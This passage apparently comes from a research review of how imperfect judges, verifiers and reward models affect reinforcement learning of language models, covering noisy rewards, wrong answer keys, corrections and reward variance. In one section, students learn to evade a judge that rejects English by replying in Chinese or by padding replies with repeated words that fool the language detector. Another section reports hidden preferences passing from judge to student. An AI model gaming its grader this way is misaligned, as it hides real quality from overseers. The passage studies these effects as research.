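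Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing which examples belong to the minority. They retrain the student on the labels it is most confident about, using a loss that penalizes confident disagreement less. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. All these experiments used image classifiers and trained only the final layer, so it isn't clear how far the results apply to language models. A cautious developer could still compare the subjects and styles in the judge's training data with those in the student's prompts.

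### When judge and student share a blind spot

The hardest case is when the judge and the student learned from the same data. Suppose neither can distinguish sound arguments from unsound ones, which adds 2 to the squared error of the judge's scores. The student filters out this error because it can't represent soundness, but for the same reason its own squared error can't fall below 2, so it gains nothing over the judge.

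A more capable student that can recognize soundness does no better in the linear theory. It could reach zero error, but the judge's scores do not reflect soundness, so the student learns to ignore it and has the same error of 2. A blind spot in the judge therefore causes error whether or not the student shares it. A shared bias is just as bad, because the student can represent it and copies it in full.

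If the two models have the same features, the student can reproduce the judge's scores perfectly and the misfit is zero. Any gain over the judge then has to come from limits on training, such as stopping early or using little data. A perfect judge with a capable student would also give a misfit of zero, so a developer can't tell the two cases apart without correct labels.

Adding judges may reduce the error in the averaged score without reducing the student's error. Suppose two judges share a length bias that contributes a squared error of 1. Their spelling biases are opposite, and each adds another 1, so each judge has a squared error of 2. Averaging their scores cancels the spelling biases and halves the error. But the student would have filtered out the spelling biases anyway, so its error doesn't change.

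Yue and Vance saw the same problem in language models. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers about former states, and one student stopped answering for 85% of the former capitals it had previously gotten right, the other for 95%.

A judge that shares the student's origin can also pass on preferences that nobody could spot by reading the answers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had students with 1 to 2 billion parameters write lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was the student's own base model, which they had made to prefer one animal, for instance by telling it that it loved elephants. GRPO then trained the student on the judge's scores for the lists.

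In 17 of 46 valid experiments, the student's preference moved towards the judge's preferred animal, although the lists never mentioned an animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%, and they rarely changed the student's answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of another model family, even though those judges also changed the student. They attribute this to the other family's preference showing up in its scores for different lists, which don't push the student towards the animal.

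This evidence favors judges that are unlike the student, but in tests by Malik and colleagues, reward models from the student's own lineage trained better students. Both could be true, because a related judge may be better at ranking the answers the student writes and also more likely to pass on errors the student learns easily. The experiments so far don't show which effect is larger in general.

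Correct labels can reveal a shared blind spot only if they cover it. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the missing capitals, because students of a strict judge refused about as many known answers as students whose grader rejected answers at random. Questions about former capitals made up 17 of the 750 in training, so a random sample of 50 would miss them all about a third of the time. A developer is more likely to find such an error by grouping the prompts by subject and checking a few of the judge's verdicts in each group.

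## False approvals and false rejections in reinforcement learning

A judge that marks single answers as right or wrong can make two kinds of mistake. It can reject a correct answer, as Yue and Vance's judge did with the capitals of former states, or approve a wrong one. Both are common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program or a language model checks the student's answers during training and gives each a reward of 1 or 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3. A false approval occurs when a faulty program happens to pass its software tests.

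The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge approves, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it approves. Youden's index is the difference between them:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A perfect judge has $J = 1$. A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has $J = 0$, and one that is more likely to approve a wrong answer than a correct one has a negative $J$.

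### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

Suppose 10% of a student's answers are correct. A judge that rejects everything is 90% accurate, but its $J$ is 0. Every answer gets the same reward, so the student learns nothing from GRPO. A judge that approves 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones is only 61% accurate, but its $J$ is 0.3. Out of 1,000 answers, it approves 70 correct ones and 360 wrong ones, so about five out of six approvals are mistakes. But it approves correct answers at 1.75 times the rate of wrong ones, which is enough to make correct answers more likely on average.

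A judge's accuracy also depends on how often the student is right. Once 90% of the answers are correct, the judge that rejects everything is 10% accurate and the other is 69% accurate, although neither judge has changed.

If a judge compares a correct answer with a wrong one and chooses at random when it gives both the same verdict, it picks the correct one with probability $(1+J)/2$. The judge with $J = 0.3$ therefore has a pairwise accuracy of 65%. $J$ plays the same role as $1-2\eta$ did for flipped preference labels.

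*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. The table shows some of the error rates it collects and the $J$ calculated from them. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Judge and material | False approvals | False rejections | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
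| AceMath reward model, artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak rubric judge, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak rubric judge, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

Rule-based judges tend to err by rejecting correct answers and language models by approving wrong ones, though the reward model is an exception. All five judges are far better than chance on average, but a judge's error rate can vary widely with the difficulty of the problem. Another judge in the survey rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of its problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

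### How the sign of J sets the direction

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether a judge's errors only slow training down or can reverse it. Their simplest model has one prompt and two outcomes. The student gives a wrong answer with probability $p$ and a correct one otherwise, and the judge's errors are random. The judge then approves a share

$$q = \text{TPR}\,(1-p) + \text{FPR}\,p = \text{TPR} - Jp$$

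of all answers, and the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. In a large group, GRPO therefore gives a correct answer an average advantage of $(\text{TPR}-q)/\sigma$ and a wrong one $(\text{FPR}-q)/\sigma$. The gap between them is $J/\sigma$.

When a student is wrong 90% of the time, the judge with $J = 0.3$ approves 43% of its answers. Correct answers get an average advantage of 0.55 and wrong ones get −0.06, a gap of 0.61. With a perfect judge, the gap would be 3.33.

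This gap drives the change in the share of wrong answers. With $k$ for the learning rate,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -k\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

One factor of $p(1-p)$ appears because GRPO needs both correct and incorrect answers to make a comparison. The other appears because an update barely changes the probabilities of a student that is already nearly certain. A student that never answers correctly therefore never starts to learn, regardless of the judge.

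Everything else on the right-hand side is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone determines the direction. If $J$ is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero. If $J$ is zero, the average update vanishes and the share only drifts at random. If $J$ is negative, the share rises towards one.

This is the basis for the claim that noise slows training but doesn't change its end point, as long as $J$ is positive. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a judge with $J = 0.5$ takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. That rule of thumb leaves out $\sigma$, which random errors usually raise. With $J = 0.3$, a student that is right half the time learns 3.3 times more slowly than it would from a perfect judge, but one that is right 10% of the time learns 5.5 times more slowly.

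The claim also depends on leaving out the penalty that keeps the student near its reference model. Many training runs include this penalty, and for them the theory predicts that noise changes the end point too. In the theory, training stops where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the reference. A smaller $J$ weakens the pull of the reward, so the student stops earlier and ends up worse.

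### The code-generation experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. They treated a test suite's verdicts as correct, flipped them at chosen rates, and left out the reference penalty. Each figure is the share of 594 held-out problems that the student solved at the first attempt, averaged over five runs. The student solved 12.8% before training.

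| $J$ | False approvals | False rejections | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The change of direction at $J = 0$ is clear. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ is more severe than such a small negative value would suggest, perhaps because a failing student writes answers that run past the length limit. The software gives these answers a reward of zero even if they were on the way to being correct, which lowers $J$ further.

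The experiment provides much less evidence about the end point. Training stopped after two passes through the data, when the students were still ranked by $J$, and Rad and colleagues say they take no position on where the curves would have ended.

False approvals did more harm than false rejections at the same $J$, and the equation can explain why. Early on, when the student is wrong 87% of the time, the judge that never approves a wrong answer gives few rewards, which keeps $\sigma$ small and increases the effect of each one. In large groups, the student would initially learn about 2.3 times as fast with this judge as with the one that approves 70% of wrong answers. In groups of eight, as in the experiment, the factor falls to about 1.25, because nearly three-quarters of the first judge's groups contain no approvals. Once most of the student's answers are correct, false rejections become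 more harmful than false approvals.

This may be why *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports the opposite result. Its students, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on school mathematics, and false rejections hurt them more than false approvals did. The equation would predict this if the students already solved most of those problems. The paper also finds that the gap between noisy and clean training persisted as computing power grew, with sharply diminishing returns. However, the equation requires longer training, while the experiments used the added computing power to have the student write more answers per question, which makes each update more reliable.

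Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, come closer to supporting the claim. They trained two students on sums with long decimals and flipped 20% or 50% of the verdicts on either correct or wrong answers. Moderate noise delayed learning but had little effect on the final score. In tests of another method that Gupta and Joshi describe, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Those runs had a fixed length and a reference penalty, conditions under which a lower final score is expected. So for a developer with a limited budget, a judge's random errors usually reduce final quality somewhat, even if unlimited training would in theory restore it.

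### Rejections the student can learn to avoid

A judge's $J$ can also change because the student changes. Egashira and colleagues had a judge reject every correct answer that contained a common formatting mark. The student first stopped using the mark, then learned the arithmetic, and its final performance was close to that of a student trained with a perfect judge.

The next experiment used a judge that rejected everything in English. At the start it approved almost nothing, so its $J$ was close to zero. But it did approve a few answers, and training made similar answers more common. The Qwen student learned to reply in Chinese. The OLMo student filled its replies with repeated English words, which the language detector failed to recognize as English. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. A student can't get around a judge that rejects every answer on a subject, because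 no change of style earns a reward there.

### Random flips and the 40% result

The best-known evidence that a student can learn from unreliable rewards comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with PPO. For a random share of questions, they reversed the rewards for all the student's answers, so that wrong answers received 1 and correct ones 0. The student scored about 5% on MATH-500 before training. Its best score was 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% with 40% of questions reversed. Training failed when 50% were reversed, because the rewards then carry no information.

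Simple arithmetic explains most of the result, though Lv and colleagues may also be right that rewarding wrong answers does some good because they often contain useful reasoning. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, point out that reversing a whole group of rewards in GRPO exactly reverses its advantages. If this happens with probability $f$, the average update is $1-2f$ times the clean one. At $f = 0.4$, it is a fifth of its normal size and in the same direction. The setting also helped, because accuracy levelled off within 150 steps of 128 questions each. That is at most 19,200 of the 57,000 available questions, so the student probably never met the same reversed question twice.

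Plesner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on only 374 programming problems. The model saw each problem many times, with new flips drawn each time. At flip rates up to 20%, its score, averaged over two late checkpoints, was within one point of the score from clean training. At 30%, it was about two points below. With so few runs, the true losses could be several points larger.

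In the programming experiment, flipping the rewards of single answers did more damage than flipping those of whole groups, although Lv and colleagues had expected single flips to do little more than slow training. At a rate of 10%, the student's best score was 0.864 with single answers flipped and 0.891 with whole groups flipped, against 0.900 with clean rewards. GRPO's normalization is a likely reason. If all eight answers to a problem are correct, flipping the whole group leaves the rewards equal and produces no update, but flipping one gives that correct answer a lower reward than the other seven, and GRPO punishes it heavily.

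The student's ability also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed in the same experiments when 30% of questions were reversed, even though the equation predicts only slower learning at $J = 0.4$. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) attributes such differences to pretraining, and reports that a Llama model given further pretraining on mathematics responded to reinforcement learning much as Qwen does.

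Lv and colleagues also trained models on open-ended questions, using reward models of different accuracy as judges. GPT-4o then compared the trained models on 200 prompts. The model trained with the 85% accurate judge beat the one trained with the 75% accurate judge by a net 4% of comparisons, a margin too small to distinguish from chance. It beat the one trained with the 65% accurate judge by a net 25% or so. The 65% accurate judge's scores were also much closer together, so its lower accuracy may not fully explain the larger gap.

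### Wrong answers in the answer key

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the idea that bad labels are nearly harmless. They mainly challenge an experiment from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which a student learned surprisingly well from an answer key supposedly containing only wrong answers. The key consisted of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own answers that had been marked wrong. When Zhu and Kang checked 20 of them, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checking software had failed to recognize an equivalent form. A full check with GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and manual samples removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

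The same Qwen model, trained with GRPO on this cleaned-up set of wrong answers, finished 8.5 to 10.0 points below a model trained on correct answers, depending on the test. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The gap grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Given several attempts at each problem, the model solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than it had before training.

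Real annotation errors did similar damage. BIRD is a dataset for Text2SQL, which turns an ordinary question into a database query. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of its training examples by hand and corrected 372. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected version. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original errors. Training went through the 600 examples ten times, so each error could affect the student repeatedly.

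### Why the two results are compatible

Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement to differences in the kind of error. A wrong answer key rewards the same mistake every time the question comes up, whereas a mistake rewarded by a random flip is likely to be punished the next time.

A wrong answer key makes Youden's index, $J$, negative on that question. Suppose a student gives the correct answer half the time, the key's wrong answer 30% of the time and other wrong answers 20% of the time. The judge approves none of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so $J = -0.6$. The following comparison of the two kinds of error assumes that all mislabelled questions are like this one.

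| Error | Average $J$ | $J$ on each question |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of questions reversed at random, redrawn each time | 0.2 | 0.2 on all of them |
| 20% of questions with a wrong key | 0.68 | 1 on four-fifths, −0.6 on one-fifth |

More training on the first judge's verdicts improves the student on every question. The second judge has a much better average, but more training on its verdicts makes the student worse on a fifth of the questions. This problem can't be detected from either average $J$ or average accuracy.

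One result still doesn't fit the equation. With a key in which every answer is wrong, $J$ is negative or zero on every question, so the equation predicts collapse on the training questions. Yet the student did better on the tests at a single attempt than before training. A likely reason is that particular wrong numbers don't carry over to new questions, just as judges' errors about single answers hardly spread in Yue and Vance's experiment. More general habits do carry over, such as putting the answer in a box and perhaps settling for the first idea. Because the wrong key consisted of mistakes the student already tended to make, the student earned rewards 149% higher than with the correct key. Its answers also became shorter and less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

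A wrong key can mislead a student only if the student gives the key's answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, tested wrong keys that the student was very unlikely to produce. All the student's answers to such a question earn zero, so $J$ is zero and the student learns nothing from it. Even so, with 800 training problems, raising the share of these keys from 10% to 50% lowered a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average over six mathematics tests from 44.5 to 36.1, compared with 24.8 before training.

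### Correcting for known error rates

If a judge's error rates are known, a developer can adjust the rewards so that the errors cancel on average. For random errors, the average reward for an answer is $\text{FPR} + J r^*$, where $r^*$ is the reward it deserves. Replacing each reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

therefore gives the deserved reward on average. With the judge that approves 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, an approval becomes worth 2 and a rejection −1.33. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0. This is Natarajan and colleagues' correction applied to rewards, and Cai and colleagues call it the backward correction. As $J$ shrinks, the corrected rewards grow and so does their random variation.

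Their forward correction changes the weights of approvals and rejections instead, and it needs only the false rejection rate. If that rate is 0.3, for example, each approval can get a weight of 0.3 and each rejection a weight of −0.7. Correct answers then average $0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$, and wrong ones average $0.4 \times 0.3 - 0.6 \times 0.7 = -0.3$. The student learns only by avoiding wrong answers, but the average update still points in the right direction. Cai and colleagues found that the forward version learned faster and coped better with heavy noise. They estimate the false rejection rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers.

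The correction has to come after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel it. At that point, it mostly makes the update steps larger. Egashira and colleagues describe it as effectively a change in the learning rate, as the theory would suggest when error rates are the same on every question.

The gains from correction depend on the kind of error. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the judge wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, but added only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* also estimates the flip rates before correcting the updates. According to the survey, it improved results in mathematics by up to 6.7 points.

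Neither kind of correction can reverse a negative $J$ without information about which questions have one. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true share of wrong keys, 50%, and compared it with four other improved versions of GRPO. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than ordinary GRPO trained on clean data, and about the same as ordinary GRPO trained on data with the same errors. On the database task, models trained with the forward correction were still 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than models trained on the corrected examples.

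Fixing individual verdicts has worked better. TinyV, a small model described in the survey, rechecks only the answers that a rule has rejected. In one collection of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Using TinyV during training added 2.6 to 2.8 points and took 6% more time per step.

Yang and colleagues correct the answer keys. Early in training, the student improves about equally on questions with right and wrong keys, because what it learns from the correctly keyed questions carries over to the others. Their method replaces a question's key with the student's most common answer if that answer has stayed the same over time and is becoming more common. When half the keys were wrong answers that the student did not give, this raised the average score from 36.1 to 44.9, slightly above the score without correction when only 10% of the keys were wrong. When the wrong keys were answers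 the student did give, the average gain across all shares of wrong keys was 3.9 points.

This repair relies on the student's most frequent answer being correct, so it would confirm a firmly held misconception. Developers could still use the same signal to find questions to check. If a student keeps giving one answer and the judge keeps rejecting it, either the student has a firm misconception or the answer key is wrong. An expert can find out which is more common by checking a few dozen such questions.

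## How far apart a judge's scores lie, and where its errors fall

A judge's accuracy doesn't reflect how far apart its scores are or how much harm its mistakes do, and both matter in reinforcement learning. If the answers to a prompt get nearly equal scores, the student can learn very slowly even from a judge that never makes a mistake. Some mistakes hold the student back, while others make no difference or even help.

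### Why close scores slow training

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning changes the student's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[(r(y) - \bar r)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

where the average runs over the student's answers to a prompt and $\bar r$ is their mean score. Each answer gets a push in proportion to how far its score lies above or below the mean, so equal scores produce no update, as in GRPO. More generally, the size of the update can't exceed the standard deviation of the scores times a factor that depends only on the student. The square of that standard deviation is the reward variance.

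Suppose a student gives two answers equally often. Judge A scores them 0.50 and 0.51, and judge B scores them 0 and 1. Both judges are 100% accurate, but judge A's reward variance is 10,000 times smaller. The student follows the same path under both judges but takes 100 times as long with judge A.

The difference becomes permanent when a penalty keeps the student close to its reference model. With a penalty weight of 0.05, judge A's student ends up giving the better answer only 55% of the time, while judge B's student almost always gives it.

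*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves a general version of this for language models. The time $t$ that training needs to raise the student's average true quality by a chosen amount satisfies

$$t \;\ge\; \frac{C}{(\text{average reward variance})^{1/3}}$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the gain, the penalty, the length of the answers and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights. With the same $C$, the bound is about 22 times higher for judge A than for judge B. The harder part of the proof is ruling out that a small update at the start grows quickly. The researchers show that low variance also keeps the higher derivatives small, so the student stays near its starting point for a long time.

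The theorem gives only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. $C$ also shrinks with the square of the answer length, which makes the bound far too loose to predict how long a real run will take.

A second theorem covers a simplified student with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. Some perfectly accurate judges train this student arbitrarily slowly, while some almost completely inaccurate ones train it fast. An inaccurate judge of this kind gives one excellent answer a score of 1 and all the others low scores in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, it orders at most 0.2% of pairs correctly, but those pairs all contain the excellent answer, the only one the student needs to learn. This works only if the student already gives that answer reasonably often.

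### Faster training from less accurate judges

To test the theory, the researchers used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the ground truth. They trained five other reward models on pairs labeled by ArmoRM, varying how many of the pairs came from the student, Pythia 2.8B. They made a sixth judge by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which keeps the ranking of answers to each prompt but nearly erases the differences between their scores on that half.

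They also rescaled each judge's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 over all prompts and answers. On that scale, the reward variance is roughly the share of the variation between answers to the same prompt. The rest is variation between prompts, for instance because a judge gives higher scores on easy questions. This variation doesn't help the student choose between answers.

| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the student's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
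|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the student | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The shrunken judge improved the student much more slowly than less accurate judges did. Early in training, a learned judge produced a bigger gain than ArmoRM, although ArmoRM was the measure of success. The advantage didn't last, because true quality levelled off sooner under the learned judges. Under the perfectly accurate judges, the student also reached a given quality with less drift from the starting model.

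Across six judges, the gain in true quality early in training had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the student's own answers, and 0.94 with the average of the two. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the two measures rank the five learned judges in exactly the same order. Only the shrunken judge, which no developer would build, separates the two explanations.

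In four other versions of the experiment, all with a smaller student, the correlation between variance and true gain was only 0.26 to 0.41. Variance was a much better predictor of how fast the judge's own score rose, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.98 across all five versions. So widely spaced scores make the student change quickly, but the judge has to be accurate for the change to be an improvement.

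### The best judge depends on the student

Reward variance depends on the student as well as the judge, because a judge may give clearly different scores to one student's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. So a judge that works well for one student may work badly for another. An experiment to test this used four public reward models as judges and six students. The table shows each student's gain in ArmoRM's score, averaged over three runs, with the judge's score on the original RewardBench in brackets.

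| Student | GRM-Llama (90.9) | GRM-Gemma (88.4) | Tulu (74.5) | RM-Gemma (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

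The judge with the highest benchmark score was the best choice for four of the six students, though its lead on one of those four is within the noise. The Tulu judge, which scored 16 points lower on the benchmark, was the best for one version of Llama 3.2 1B and the worst for the other. With every student, RM-Gemma had the highest reward variance and the scores it gave rose the most, but it was too inaccurate to be the best judge for any of them.

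The differences in the table are mostly small, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* reports a larger one. A small reward model from InternLM was the best of 13 judges for OLMo 2 1B. The same judge lowered the true score of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct by 1.9, while the other 12 raised it by 0.35 to 0.46.

### Whether rescaling solves the problem

Multiplying judge A's scores by 100 would give them the same gap as judge B's. GRPO equalizes the gaps automatically when it divides by the group's standard deviation, so both judges produce advantages of −1 and 1.

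If the scores are exact, the reply is correct and weakens the main experiment. The researchers trained with RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares each answer's score with those of the other answers to the same prompt, but doesn't divide by their spread. GRPO does divide by the spread, separately for each prompt, so it would undo the shrinking on half of the prompts. The shrunken judge should then train about as well as ArmoRM.

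The researchers used GRPO only to repeat the comparison of public judges. GRM-Gemma was the best judge for Pythia 1B and GRM-Llama for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, while for the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B the four judges were too close to separate. The best judge still depended on the student, but variance was a poor guide to which judge was best, since GRM-Gemma had the lowest variance with all three students. This may be because the experiments sampled two answers per prompt, and with only two, GRPO's advantages depend on which answer scores higher, not on the size of the difference.

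The researchers answer that rescaling also magnifies noise, and in preliminary experiments they found that multiplying the scores didn't change the pattern. Noise matters here if it doesn't shrink along with the scores. If judge A's scores vary from call to call with a standard deviation of 0.02, it ranks the better answer first only 64% of the time, and multiplying everything by 100 doesn't change that. The same amount of noise would almost never change judge B's ranking.

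Rescaling can't break ties, such as those Zhang and colleagues counted. If judge A rounds to one decimal place, both answers score 0.5, and multiplying the scores leaves them equal.

Dividing by the spread also magnifies the random errors in a group's scores when its answers are equally good, as it probably did with the single flipped rewards in the experiment by Plesner and colleagues. Low variance in the scores is therefore a fault only when the answers differ in quality.

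### Errors that help, errors that hurt and errors that hardly matter

To work out which of a judge's mistakes affect training, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyses a simplified student with a single prompt. When the possible answers have no features in common, the push on answer $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

that is, the answer's probability times its lead over the average score.

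A judge's error on an answer that the student almost never gives hardly matters, because the answer's small probability makes the resulting training update tiny. The paper proves that if two sets of scores differ only on rare answers, the students trained on them stay close together for a limited time. But this guarantee weakens exponentially as training goes on, so it doesn't cover a long run in which an overrated answer gradually becomes common, which is how overoptimization can begin.

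An error is also usually harmless if the judge still scores the answer below average. When the average is 0, a terrible answer that gets −0.5 instead of −1 still becomes less likely. The exception is an excellent answer, which the student then learns to avoid.

Some of the judge's errors even speed up learning. In the paper's simulations, the best answer has a true score of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and the rest have −1. The table shows one step with these scores for a student that rarely gives the best answer.

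| | Best answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's starting probability | 1% | 60% | 39% |
| Push with the true scores | 0.009 | 0.42 | −0.43 |
| Push if the judge gives the mediocre answer −1 | 0.020 | −0.012 | −0.008 |

With the true scores, the push on the mediocre answer is 47 times as strong as the push on the best one. Since the probabilities must add up to 100%, the best answer becomes rarer at first even though it has the highest score. Soon the student gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, and the average score approaches 0.8. The best answer then scores only 0.2 above average, and the push on it is that lead multiplied by its tiny probability, so progress almost stops. If the judge underrates the mediocre answer, only the best answer scores above average, and it becomes more common from the first step.

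This error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. But the guaranteed speed-up grows very slowly as the best answer gets rarer. Making the best answer a million times rarer multiplies the guaranteed speed-up by less than three.

The example also shows that reward variance measured before training doesn't always predict how fast the student learns. The true scores start with a variance of 0.77 and the mistaken ones with 0.04, yet the student learns faster from the mistaken ones, because the true scores' variance collapses once the student settles on the mediocre answer.

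In the same analysis, one harmful error is a middling score for a bad but common answer. The student can get stuck on that answer even though the judge scores the best answer higher.

Whether a judge should underrate a mediocre answer depends on how closely it resembles the best one. If the two are similar, learning the mediocre answer helps the student learn the best one, and the student may even need credit for the mediocre answer to make further progress. If the two have opposing features, the student may never reach the best answer unless the judge underrates the mediocre one.

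Partial credit can cause the same problem in practice. The researchers trained Qwen3 1.7B with GRPO to obey two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. Partial credit gave half a point for each constraint, while all-or-nothing scoring gave a point only if the answer met both. When one constraint was much easier at first, the student sometimes learned only that one under partial credit. Under all-or-nothing scoring, it learned both in about half of the runs. In the rest it learned neither, because it rarely met both by chance. With some other pairs of constraints, the student learned both under partial credit but not under all-or-nothing scoring. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, and students still got stuck in these runs, so that division doesn't reliably prevent the problem.

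### Counting only the errors that do harm

The researchers also propose a harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a misordered pair as an error if the rejected answer scores below the average for the student's own answers. Suppose that average is 0.5, and the judge gives the chosen answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.3. The order is wrong, but training would still make the rejected answer less likely. A developer can estimate the average from about ten of the student's answers to each prompt.

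They trained four students with RLOO under each of 13 reward models, again with ArmoRM as the truth. The table below shows rank correlations from the published results for three of the students. The last two columns show how much of the best available gain a developer would lose by picking the judge with the highest accuracy.

| Student | Correlation with ordinary accuracy | Correlation with harm-aware accuracy | Gain lost, ordinary | Gain lost, harm-aware |
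|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |

Harm-aware accuracy did better for the two Llama students, but not by enough to rely on. With only 13 judges, even a correlation of 0.4 could easily be chance. The narrow range of ordinary accuracy, from 78% to 86% across the judges, also limited how much it could predict. Giving more weight to pairs that the student was likely to produce, as the theory of rare answers suggests, didn't consistently help.

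Harm-aware accuracy also has a weakness in its definition, because a judge that scores every test answer below the student's own answers gets 100%, even if it ranks every pair wrongly. The InternLM judge had a disastrous effect on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, yet its harm-aware accuracy was 85.0%, the same as that of a judge that improved the student by 0.39.

### Groups with nothing to compare

When only the correctness of the final answer matters, a judge has nothing to rank in a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. If a student solves a problem 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one. If it solves the problem half the time, fewer than 1% of such groups are all right or all wrong.

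Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, show how much this can limit the value of a better judge. They compared two judges based on the same 27-billion-parameter model. Each judge estimated the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem was correct, without seeing the answer key. One took its estimate from the model's ordinary next-word probabilities, and the other used a version of the model that their company had trained to make decisions. They calibrated both judges on the same 1,024 labelled answers from other models.

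The second judge was better during the training of Qwen3 1.7B. Its estimates were off by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 14.1 for the ordinary judge. When only one answer in a group of eight was correct, the second judge ranked that answer first 59.3% of the time, and the ordinary judge did so 52.3% of the time.

| Reward | Student's score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
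| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Decision-trained judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The better judge's lead of 1.3 points is too small to distinguish from chance, and each student had only one training run. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that in 57% of training groups, the eight answers were all right or all wrong, so better ranking could help in only 43% of groups. There was also little to gain, since even the answer key beat the ordinary judge by only 1.4 points. For a student like this one, choosing problems that it solves about half the time might help more than improving the judge.

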